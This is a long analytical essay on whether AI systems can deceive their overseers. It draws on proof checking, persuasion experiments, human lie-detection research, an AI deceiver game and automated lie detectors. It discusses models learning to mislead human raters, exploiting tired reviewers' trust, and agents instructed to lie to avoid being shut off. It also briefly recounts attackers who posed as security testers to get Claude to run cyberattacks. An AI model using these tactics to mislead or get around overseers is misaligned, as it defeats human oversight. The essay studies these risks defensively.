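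The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, showed how people can deal with these problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked the proof.

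The human-readable version was much less useful, because no person could have verified the result by reading it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one of the checkers, which comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. Breitner, a Lean developer, built it after AI models became good at finding bugs and people began to wonder whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof. He had not seen an agent try to exploit Lean bugs without being asked to. The public collection had 36 checkers by December.

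An overseer's judgement is much harder to back up in this way. A company can't hire 36 reviewers with differently designed minds, so its reviewers may all make the same mistake. Reviewers also get tired, and a confident tone can persuade them to skip a step. A proof checker applies the same rules to every line, however confident the argument sounds.

### How many conversations would it take?

Persuasion experiments usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, often on a 100-point scale. People differ so much that one person's answer is very weak evidence of whether a message works. A developer comparing two versions of a model has to average over many conversations.

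Suppose n people talk to each version and their final ratings have a standard deviation of s. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

s√(2/n)

Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For this, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Setting d equal to 2.8s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

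n = 2 × 2.8² × s²/d² ≈ 16 s²/d²

If the standard deviation is 20 points, the developer needs 6,400 conversations per version to detect a one-point difference. The table is based on an assumed length of nine minutes per conversation.

| Difference to detect | Conversations per version | Total time for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 64 | 19 hours |
| 5 points | 256 | 77 hours |
| 1 point | 6,400 | 1,920 hours |
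| 0.1 points | 640,000 | 192,000 hours |

By contrast, running a proof checker once shows whether a particular formal proof is valid. Running it another 6,399 times would add almost nothing.

Asking people for a rating before the conversation as well as after it can reduce the noise. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required number from 6,400 to about 2,300. Training also doesn't require a separate significance test for every small change. Each noisy result can adjust the model slightly, and the errors partly cancel out over many conversations. The formula doesn't rule out a model learning from feedback on persuasion, though it implies that this would take many conversations.

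The ratings are harder to interpret. A conversation may contain dozens of sentences, any of which could have changed the person's mind, and the change may fade by the following week. To learn deception in particular, a model would need to know whether the person came to believe something false and still believed it after checking. A participant might pretend to be convinced out of politeness, and a suspicious overseer might pretend in order to see what the model does next.

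The noise is much less of a problem when the outcome is a clear decision. Suppose overseers approve an honest report 50% of the time and a misleading one 60% of the time. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no result near 50% is about 0.5, so the formula gives 400 reports of each kind. If the misleading report raised approval to 90%, a few dozen would be enough. Training on human approval uses this kind of decision, so the noise in opinion surveys does little to stop a model from learning to mislead its raters.

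### Is there a low limit to persuasive skill?

Even with perfect feedback, an AI might not have much more to learn about persuasion. The researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has argued that persuasion has a low skill ceiling, meaning that the best possible persuader wouldn't be far ahead of a good one. Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling, because two competent players always draw. Chess has a high one, and its ratings show that a small group of players can reliably beat almost everyone else.

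According to Gietelink Oldenziel, there is no comparable group of persuaders. Famous politicians usually rise to power only once or twice, perhaps because they were in the right place at the right time. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly low level their success depends more on finding the right customers and making many attempts. He thinks high skill ceilings are most common in formal systems with clear rules and little noise, such as mathematics, and that human reactions are too unpredictable for much extra skill to help.

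People who replied to him gave several reasons to doubt this. One cited Lyndon Johnson, whose biography suggests extraordinary political talent. Another accepted the argument for speeches to large crowds but not for private conversations, where a persuader can use what it knows about one person. People's wishes often conflict, and someone who could see those conflicts might be able to use one wish against another. A middle position was that greater intelligence would keep improving persuasion in an unpredictable world, but by less and less.

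Noise can also hide skill without limiting it. A strong poker player can't reliably beat a weaker one in a single hand, but can over thousands. A politician gets only a few elections, so we would have trouble recognising great political talent even if it existed. An AI system, by contrast, could take part in millions of conversations.

The observation about salespeople is not very reassuring either, because software has an advantage if success depends mainly on finding the right audience and making many attempts. But an overseer who sees every attempt may become more suspicious after the first few, which would give a review team some protection that isolated customers don't have.

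### Training a model to change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested whether training can overcome the problems of noisy feedback. The study involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with several statements on an issue, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated the statements again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

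The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from an earlier stage. In the second, they trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to serve as a reward model, predicting how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each of its turns, the persuading model produced 12 or 20 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

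The table shows the effect of both methods on two Llama models, along with two other comparisons. All changes are in percentage points.

| What the researchers compared | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Telling the larger Llama model to make up information | −0.73 | −2.51 |
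| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Imitation produced a change small enough to be chance. This fits the idea that imitation keeps a model near the level of its examples, although the examples here came from other AI conversations. The reward model worked much better, raising the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9. With it, the Llama model was at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

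Commercial models gained less, improving by 0.63 points on average, with no gain in one experiment and 0.80 points in the other. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20, reliably detecting a 0.63-point difference would take about 16,000 conversations per version, so it isn't surprising that the two experiments disagree. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' possible replies may have been too similar for choosing among them with the reward model to help much. That would mean a small σ in the formula for choosing messages.

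This method used the reward model only to choose among replies, not to train the persuading model. Full reinforcement learning might achieve more, but it might also find replies that the reward model overrates, as happened with the faulty judges in earlier experiments on human approval. The researchers think their gain is probably a minimum, partly because every set of replies came from the same prompt. Choosing among different persuasive strategies as well would have given the reward model a wider range of replies to score.

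The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Storytelling and appeals to a listener's values worked less well.

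The inaccurate claims seem to have been a side effect. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Its persuasiveness fell slightly, which could have been chance. Across all conditions, false claims had no clear link with persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Training can therefore make a model more persuasive without teaching it to deceive well, although listeners still heard more false statements.

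The amount of information doesn't explain all of the gain in persuasion. Comparing different instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. If the same estimate applied, those claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the models' 2.32-point gain. The reward model probably also increased persuasion in some other way, such as through better arguments or a more appealing tone.

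The results also provide some evidence about the skill ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. For people who initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.5 points. These effects are large for a short conversation but far from complete control over what people think. The researchers also mention theories that persuasion has hard psychological limits. Their experiments can't show where those limits are, because they tested whether models could move average opinion and didn't include weeks of effort to change one important decision.

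### Simulated listeners and a billion users

A developer who finds real conversations too slow could use another model to play the listener. A simulated listener can answer the same question thousands of times without a break. If it catches a lie, the developer can reset its memory and try a different one, which is impossible with a real person.

However, the persuading model would learn what convinces the simulation. If a simulated engineer always accepts a report that contains a table, the model will learn to add tables, even if real engineers ignore them. More training makes it better at exploiting such quirks, and its progress may eventually stop carrying over to people. Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate simulated users, but never had to manipulate real ones.

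Researchers can correct some of these errors by regularly testing the simulation against people, which is much cheaper than using people for every training step. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about how people react, so a simulated listener doesn't have to be built from nothing. The simulation will probably be most accurate for common situations, such as a shopper hesitating over a purchase, and less accurate for an experienced overseer who knows that the system may be trying to mislead them.

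Large companies can also use feedback from their users. If a company has a billion users and one in 10,000 gives useful feedback on any given day, it can collect 100,000 conversations a day. At that rate, it could detect a one-point difference between two versions in about three hours, and a tenth of a point in about two weeks.

But most user feedback doesn't show whether a statement was true. A company can see that someone bought a product or kept using the service, but usually can't tell whether a false belief was the reason. Such feedback can reward manipulation, but would be less useful for teaching a model to maintain a specific lie under questioning. A criminal gang would have a clearer measure of success, because it knows which of its claims are false and how much money they bring in.

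Software developers also get fairly clear feedback from code review, because the overseer accepts or rejects each change and later tests may show whether it worked. If training penalises faults that people find months later, an agent has less reason to hide them, unless it can make discovery unlikely.

### Did mathematics come first?

AI now has a very strong record in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August. In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including the Unique Games proof and a proof that randomness adds nothing essential to computation with very little memory. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports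 that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, came in November.

Ngo was right that AI could become extraordinarily good at mathematics without first taking over the world. It is less clear whether mathematics came before persuasion. In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes this forecast and argues that the answer depends on whether we look at experiments or real life. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems were already more persuasive than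 expert humans in written conversations in June 2026, but Tadepalli finds little sign of similar success outside studies.

Beating an expert by a few points on an opinion scale is also a much smaller achievement than solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. This difference fits the arguments from checkable rewards and skill ceilings, but it doesn't show which of them is responsible. AI companies have also put far more visible effort into mathematics than into persuasion, and few would publicize work on training a model to deceive its users.

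None of these experiments directly measures whether deception is harder than mathematics. The experiments with political conversations measured persuasion, including persuasion by accurate information, and participants had volunteered to talk to the model. A person checking an agent's work may be more alert and can inspect files that the agent didn't mention. But that person may also have less time and may need to trust the agent on some technical points.

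The results also give Yudkowsky's reply some support. The systems that proved these theorems were general language models, or close relatives of them, rather than the kind of narrow theorem prover that he considered relatively safe. The same kind of model can write a sales pitch or play a suspicious customer. Companies want one model that can do many jobs, so the leading developers have not built their systems with the separation that Ngo thought possible in principle.

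This still doesn't prove that mathematical reasoning makes a model better at manipulation. General models learn about people from their training text and from later training on conversations, whether or not they also learn to prove theorems. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among models with the same conversation training, ten times more computing in pretraining added about 1.8 points of persuasion, which suggests that general ability helps modestly. But the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive (11.8 points) than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), both of which were probably much larger. Specific training seems to have mattered more than size.

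A better test would take two copies of the same model, train one further on formal proofs alone, and compare how well each misleads people who can question it and check its claims. If the extra training made the model better at misleading them, Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars would look much stronger. If it improved only the model's mathematics, developers might be able to keep improving models at research without making them much better at deceit, at least while the training stayed that narrow.

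Another weakness of the evolutionary argument is that people evolved among liars who talked at human speed and usually knew about as much as their listeners. When a model produces 25 factual claims in nine minutes, few people could check them as fast as they arrive. An overseer can reduce this advantage by slowing the exchange down and asking for evidence that a program can test, which makes the job a little more like checking a proof.

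## How good are people at noticing deception?

Psychologists have tested how well people catch each other's lies since at least the 1940s, and people usually do only slightly better than chance. They should do better than that if evolution made people hard to deceive.

In a typical experiment, volunteers make statements of about 52 seconds on their opinions or something they have seen, and normally half of the statements are lies. About 40 other people each judge 16 statements, usually on video and always from strangers. The judges have no training or equipment, and they have to decide on the spot without looking for evidence. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges in total. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they called more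 than half of all statements true, a tendency psychologists call truth bias.

The result hardly changes from one setting to another. No group of participants averaged more than 73%, and the highest scores came from small experiments, as one would expect if they were due to luck. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors did no better than other people who judged the same statements. Across all the studies, these professionals were more inclined to doubt what they heard, whether the speaker was honest or lying.

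Judges who saw a video without sound were right about half the time. Those who read a transcript did about as well as those who could see and hear the speaker. An overseer who reads a model's messages therefore loses little by not seeing a face.

### Why people miss lies

Psychologists have suggested that people are poor at detecting lies either because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few reliable signs to find. Surveys seemed to support the first explanation. In 51 of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact, but liars don't look away more than honest people do.

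Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other by splitting accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = signs available × consistency of judges × match between them

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

All of these numbers are correlations, so 1 would be perfect. The 0.36 measures how well a speaker's behaviour reveals whether they are lying. The 0.63 measures how well the same kinds of behaviour predict the judges' verdicts, and the 0.93 measures how closely the signs judges respond to match the real ones. If the match were perfect, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If judges also applied the signs with complete consistency, it would still reach only 0.36. People average 0.56 when they judge other things from uncertain signs, such as a student's ability from their work in class.

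Lies are hard to notice mainly because they leave few signs. People say they watch the eyes, but eye contact has little to do with whom they judge to be lying. They are much more likely to suspect someone who seems unsure or incompetent, or whose story lacks detail. Liars do give slightly fewer details, so a lack of detail is a reasonable sign to use, but people rely on it too much.

The 0.93 is the least certain of the three numbers. Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure it directly, so they calculated it from the other figures, which came from different sets of studies. Under another plausible assumption it would be between 0.73 and 0.86, but the shortage of signs would still limit accuracy most. Teaching overseers a better list of signs would therefore achieve little. They would gain more from asking questions that only an honest speaker can answer easily.

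### Believing until something seems wrong

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks people are bad at noticing deception because they rarely need to do it. According to his truth-default theory, people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it might be a lie. They become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a warning from someone else, or a statement they already know to be false.

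Levine argues that this default is useful because most statements are honest. We can see why by applying the experiments' average results (61% of truths and 47% of lies recognised) to settings where lies are rarer.

| Share of statements that are lies | Correct when judging each statement | Correct when believing everything | Chance that a doubted statement is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
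| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 2% | 61% | 98% | 2.4% |

If one report in 50 is false, an overseer who goes by impressions will doubt hundreds of honest reports for every ten or so false ones they catch. An overseer who believes every report will make far fewer errors but miss every lie, and a single missed lie could matter more than all the false alarms. People would also become less suspicious if they knew that lies were rare, so the figures for judging each statement probably understate their ability.

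The theory also explains why people do slightly better than chance. Levine thinks most people lie well but a few are very bad at it. If 16% of liars always gave themselves away and judges guessed at random about everyone else, overall accuracy would be 54%.

In a California murder trial, the judge made the defence wait until after the prosecution's case to give its opening statement. On appeal, the defence lawyer, Targow (2020), argued in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* that the jury had therefore heard a key witness without knowing which of her answers the defence would dispute. Targow attached Levine's 2014 paper on the theory, which holds that most lies come to light through a confession or a comparison with known facts. According to the theory, jurors would have learned little from the witness's manner.

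Other researchers doubt that people believe others by default. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare this theory with a rival account in which people use whatever information they have. The two accounts predict much of the same behaviour, so it is hard to find an experiment that can distinguish them.

### Vigilance and trust

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, raise a more basic objection to trust by default. If people examine a statement only when something looks wrong, they must already be paying some attention in order to notice. Sperber and colleagues call this attention epistemic vigilance, and they think it runs alongside the effort to understand what someone is saying. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing, and watch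 more closely when someone behaves oddly.

People may not spend effort on checking statements that don't matter to them. This could explain why some experiments seemed to show that people believe a statement before they judge whether it is true. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted while they saw the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, but they had no reason to care about the statements. When other researchers used statements that are informative when false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

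Vigilance covers both what someone says and who says it. A reliable speaker has to know the truth and be willing to share it, and young children check for both. By three they prefer informants who have been right before and who seem kind, and by four they can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. Sperber and colleagues accept that people are poor at spotting lies from behaviour, but don't think vigilance depends on that skill.

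Hugo Mercier, who worked on that paper, has since argued that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he told Rob Wiblin that most of our mistakes about whom to trust come from trusting too little. He gives the example of vaccines, which a small share of people have firmly opposed in every society that introduced them. Their stated reasons differ from place to place, so he thinks the stories about side effects are mostly justifications for an unease they already had. People do change their minds for a good argument. But when believing a message would hurt them, they usually notice who would benefit. In poker, even a brother's advice to fold is worthless, because he benefits if you fold.

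Mercier also argues that vigilance evolved because it let people accept more of what they heard without being harmed by it. He rejects the idea of an evolutionary arms race in which liars became more cunning and their victims more suspicious, because it assumes that our ancestors began by believing everything. Evidence from chimpanzees suggests that our ancestors began by distrusting each other. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because they have little reason to trust one another. Humans take in far more information from others than any other ape does.

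This changes what we should expect from evolution. If evolution had favored only resistance to deception, it could have made people ignore each other. An overseer who ignored everything a model wrote couldn't be deceived by it, but would also get no use from it.

### How people protect themselves

The experiments on lie detection are compatible with the case for vigilance, because the researchers deliberately remove information that people outside the laboratory can use to judge whether a claim is true. Suppose a builder tells a homeowner that her roof needs replacing. She probably can't tell from his face whether he is lying, but she knows that the roof is only five years old and that he would earn money from the job. She can also ask neighbours who have hired him, or get a second opinion.

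Bond and DePaulo also point out that when people describe how they discovered a lie, they rarely say that the liar's behaviour gave it away at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. Someone who lies repeatedly is therefore in a worse position than the 47% figure suggests. If each lie has an independent 5% chance of coming out later, someone who tells 50 lies has a 92% chance of being exposed at least once. The victims can then warn others and stop dealing with the liar.

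By the time a lie is discovered, the harm may already be done. Bond and DePaulo also suggest that a clever liar could deceive even someone with a good memory by telling the truth about small things, perhaps pointing out what a lie would have gained, and lying only when it would gain the most. An overseer who trusted a model with an important decision because it had been honest in many minor ones would be vulnerable to this.

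### Does a lying machine give itself away?

Some human lies fail because the liar is nervous, but a language model that writes text has no voice that could sound nervous. Developers also train models to sound helpful and confident, so a model can seem trustworthy whether or not it is telling the truth. People did not evolve with speakers like this. But the signs people give when they lie are weak, and people detect lies about as well from transcripts as from video, so losing those signs matters less than one might think. Text can also contain its own signs of lying.

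*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a detective game at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two AI agents about an invented crime, such as a hacked email account. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and were instructed to persuade the player to shut the other one off, but only one was allowed to lie. The player could ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which to shut off. Over three days, visitors completed 415 games and picked the deceiver in 56.6% of them.

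This is close to what we would expect if the suspects had been human. Bond and DePaulo also measured accuracy as d′, the gap between how honest truths and lies appear to judges, in standard deviations. Their average was 0.24. When someone has to choose which of two speakers is lying, the standard formula for expected accuracy is

Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.17) ≈ 57%

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the players asked questions and the laboratory judges mostly didn't, and a sample of 415 games leaves a margin of about five points either way. Still, nothing in the result suggests that people are much worse at judging a machine's lies than a person's.

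Most of the players' tactics didn't help. Those who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Players who accused an agent directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, perhaps because they had already made up their minds or because an accusation gave the liar a chance to deny it convincingly. Asking about specific facts, such as access logs, didn't help because both agents knew the facts of the case and the player couldn't check their answers independently.

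The deceiver's style gave it away to some extent. It asked the player a question in return about three times as often as the truthful agent, and it used hedging words like "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17%. Its answers were also slightly shorter. Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on these features, and it identified the deceiver in 75.6% of games. Even just choosing the agent that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time.

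The comparison is a little unfair to the players. The classifier learned from hundreds of games in which the researchers knew which agent was the deceiver, while most players started with no examples. The classifier also always had an honest agent to compare with the deceiver, which a real overseer might not have. The deceiver's habits may be specific to this model and these instructions, and a developer could probably train them away.

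However, the result suggests that overseers have an advantage over people who try to catch human liars. Every human liar is different, so what we learn about one may not help with the next. But thousands of overseers may deal with copies of the same model. If some of its lies come to light, they can study them and look for the same habits elsewhere, which a program may do better than a person.

### Fluent, patient and apparently disinterested

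A model could also gain unwarranted trust without telling a lie that anyone could detect. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that people treat certain qualities as signs of a trustworthy speaker because they take a human effort. Someone who speaks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, and someone who patiently answers questions for three hours probably wants to help. A language model is fluent and patient on every subject, even when it is wrong. Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals" because the model really has them, but they aren't the evidence of knowledge or helpfulness that they would be in a person.

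People have learned to discount some claims that are easy to make, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. Maynard thinks it is harder to discount what an AI writes, because the text looks as if it took effort and the model has no visible reason to mislead anyone. Users may also ask the model whether an argument is sound or a source is reliable, instead of checking for themselves. He speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, since they use AI more and are confident that they would notice a problem, but he admits that the same experience might make them better at judging it.

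Nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and Maynard leaves aside AI designed to manipulate people. He expects vigilance to hold up better when people have been warned, know the subject well, face an important decision, see the model's mistakes or compare its answers with other sources. Among overseers, a safety researcher testing a model for deception meets most of these conditions, while an engineer approving the fortieth routine change of the day may meet very few.

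The RogueAI players did little better than chance, even though they had been warned and had two agents to compare. This is consistent with Maynard, because a warning can make people more suspicious without making them more accurate, and suspicion is useful mainly when it leads someone to check. The police officers and auditors in the laboratory were also more suspicious but no more accurate.

### Which human defences still work?

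People can use plausibility to judge a machine's claims, just as they do a person's. An engineer who knows that a test takes an hour won't believe an agent that claims to have run it in two minutes. But people often use a model because it knows things they don't, and in those cases they have little basis for judging whether an answer is plausible.

Incentives are harder to recognize in a model than in a person. The homeowner knows how the builder gets paid, but a model isn't paid and seems to want nothing. Training can still make it tend to report success, if people or automatic tests rewarded it for doing so. An overseer who knows this can treat a model's claim that "the program now works" as cautiously as a builder's advice about a roof. We can't expect people to have this caution by instinct, because it depends on knowing how developers train models.

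A track record also means something different for a model. A person who lies remembers it and risks their reputation, whereas a model often begins each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and its next version may behave differently. A company can, however, test one version on more tasks in a week than an employee would do in a lifetime, but Zaman and colleagues' experiments suggest that good behaviour on one kind of task may not predict behaviour on another.

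An AI agent's deception may be easier to discover afterwards than a person's, because an overseer can compare the agent's report with its log without waiting for a witness to come forward. This protects only overseers who keep logs and read them before approving something they can't undo.

### What is left of the evolutionary argument

The premise that people are good at noticing deception is mostly wrong for single statements. A model that lied only as well as the average volunteer in laboratory studies would fool a stranger about half the time, even if the stranger expected lies. The rate could be higher outside the laboratory, where most people aren't expecting a lie.

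Evolution shaped people's ability to lie as well as their ability to detect lies. Bond and DePaulo suggest that the two may have reached a balance, since people would tell the truth less often if lying were much easier, and would rarely try to lie if detection were much better. A language model learns from text written by people who lie and people who try to catch them, so it doesn't have to discover human deception from scratch.

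The argument is stronger for deception that has to last. People remember what others told them, compare notes and ask who benefits, so even skilled human liars find it difficult to keep a false story believable. There are also few good records from which a model could learn to do it. But people need time and information to make these checks. An overseer with three minutes, no access to the files and nobody to ask is in much the same position as a judge in the laboratory experiments.

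## Can AI tell when a person is lying?

Knowing what a person is hiding can help a manipulator. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent that she will read its changes line by line, but she is tired and plans to approve them unread. An agent that could tell she was lying would know that a bad change was likely to get through.

An honest assistant also needs to know when someone is lying to it. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions attackers who told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was testing defences. Claude then carried out their cyberattacks.

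A model can sometimes learn a secret without detecting a lie, because the person reveals it. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AI Security Institute research, Gausen (2025) described games with 16,000 people who had an incentive not to share information if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen called the AI systems superhuman at extracting that information. Results on judging whether a statement is a lie are much weaker.

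### How a text lie detector works

Suppose an insurer wants a program that picks out false accident reports. It first needs a collection of reports that it already knows to be true or false. A program then turns each report into numbers, such as how many names, places and times it contains and how many words it uses about thinking. Finally, a training program looks for the weights that best separate the true reports from the false ones. With invented weights, the result might be

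P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 0.8 − 0.3 × details + 0.2 × thinking words

A report with five details and one thinking word gets a 38% chance of being a lie. One with a single detail and three thinking words gets 75%. If the insurer sets the threshold at 50%, the program flags only the second report.

More recent detectors replace the counts with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network has learned to represent meaning with. Developers can also fine-tune a whole network, such as Google's BERT, on labelled statements. The easiest method is to ask a large language model whether a statement is a lie, without training it on any labelled lies.

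Developers have to test a detector on statements it didn't train on, because it could score well on its training statements just by memorising them. They often split one collection into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. A collection that someone else gathered in a different way is a harder test.

One set of hotel reviews, used in about a quarter of the research reports on text lie detection, shows why the harder test matters. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while people paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones. A detector could separate the two by learning how paid online workers write, without learning anything about lying.

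### Twenty-five years of detectors

That figure comes from *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 289 reports describing 6,136 detectors. The paper pooled results for 3,653 of them, tested on 97 datasets, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% (uncertainty range 71.2% to 77.4%) when half the statements are lies.

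The programs are far more accurate than unaided people, who are right 54% of the time. But people who follow a structured method do about as well as the programs. They reach about 70% accuracy by scoring a statement against a checklist of features typical of real memories, and about 71% by using interview techniques that make lying more mentally demanding. Because such different methods give similar results, Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%.

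Accuracy falls by up to 4.7 points on average when researchers test a detector on a different dataset. In some studies it has fallen to chance, for instance when researchers trained a detector on lies about opinions and tested it on lies about what people intended to do.

Newer technology has helped surprisingly little. Embeddings were only 1.5 points better than simple counts and similar features. Fine-tuned BERT-type networks did 3.5 points better than older statistical methods, but large language models did 1.2 points worse than those older methods. Researchers mostly just prompted the large language models, and only 12 of the reports in this comparison used them. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review is limited evidence about the best models of late 2026.

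A more basic problem is that researchers often don't know which statements were lies. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that someone could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video that the researchers also had. In another 38%, researchers told some participants to lie and others to be truthful, then trusted them to do it. In about 26%, researchers inferred which statements were lies from something else, such as a judge's decision in a trial or the impressions of people who read the statements. People are barely better than chance at detecting lies, so a detector that perfectly matched readers' impressions would be no more accurate.

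The range of lies was also narrow. In 64% of reports the lies were complete fabrications, and in 42% the task involved fake reviews. Outside the laboratory, people more often add a false detail to a mostly true account. For example, an accident victim might describe a real crash accurately and lie only about having neck pain.

### What happens when we ask a language model?

Early chatbots had an even stronger truth bias than people do. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard called nearly every statement true, even when the prompt was meant to make them suspicious. They still had a substantial bias when told how many of the statements were lies.

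The bias can also go the other way. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to believe people when it judged what they said about their friends, but to disbelieve them when it watched them answer questions about whether they had cheated. Asking it to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. The model may have been responding to the setting, since an interrogation suggests that someone has done something wrong.

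Markowitz and Levine then tested whether models would do better if they could consult research on deception. They built seven versions of a system that looks up relevant passages from academic work and adds them to the model's prompt. Each version drew on a different theory. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 700 statements with and without this help, giving 39,200 judgements.

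Accuracy was 54.5% with the research and 54.6% without it. The share of statements that the models called true fell from 59.7% to 57.0%, the human average. The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on how often the models called statements true. The last two columns below are calculations that assume half the statements were lies and accuracy was 54.5% with both theories.

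| Theory the model consulted | Statements called true | Truths recognised | Lies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory: people are usually honest | 88.1% | 93% | 16% |
| Verifiability approach: liars avoid details that others could check | 32.2% | 37% | 72% |

The research changed how much evidence a model needed before it called something a lie, but did not make it better at telling lies from truths. An assistant told to be suspicious might therefore catch more attackers who pose as security testers, but it would also turn away many real testers.

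Fine-tuning seems to help more than instructions do. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together two years of the AI Security Institute's research, including a guessing game with 5,060 conversations. People guessed correctly 53% of the time, and the best of 35 commercial models did so about 57% of the time. A fine-tuned open model (one whose weights anyone can download) reached up to 74%.

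Part of the best commercial model's small lead over people may be luck. If 35 equally good models each judged all the conversations and made independent errors, the top score would be about 1.5 points above their real ability. Luck can't plausibly explain the fine-tuned model's much larger lead, so the conversations must have contained signs that the commercial models failed to use, though some of those signs may be specific to the game.

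### Finding the traitors in Avalon

Saad and colleagues found a similar benefit from training in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In their version, three of the five players are Good and two are Evil, and only the Evil players know who is who. Small teams go on quests, which any Evil member can secretly sabotage. After each quest the players discuss it, and a Good player called the Investigator tries to work out who is Evil.

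The Investigator can learn a lot from quest results without studying anyone's choice of words. There are six possible Evil pairs among the other four players, so each player starts with a 50% chance of being Evil. Suppose Anna and Ben go on a quest and it fails. Carl and Dina can't both be Evil, and if Evil players always sabotage their quests, Anna and Ben now each have a 60% chance of being Evil. If Anna then goes on a quest with only the Investigator and that fails too, Anna must be Evil, however convincing her denials are.

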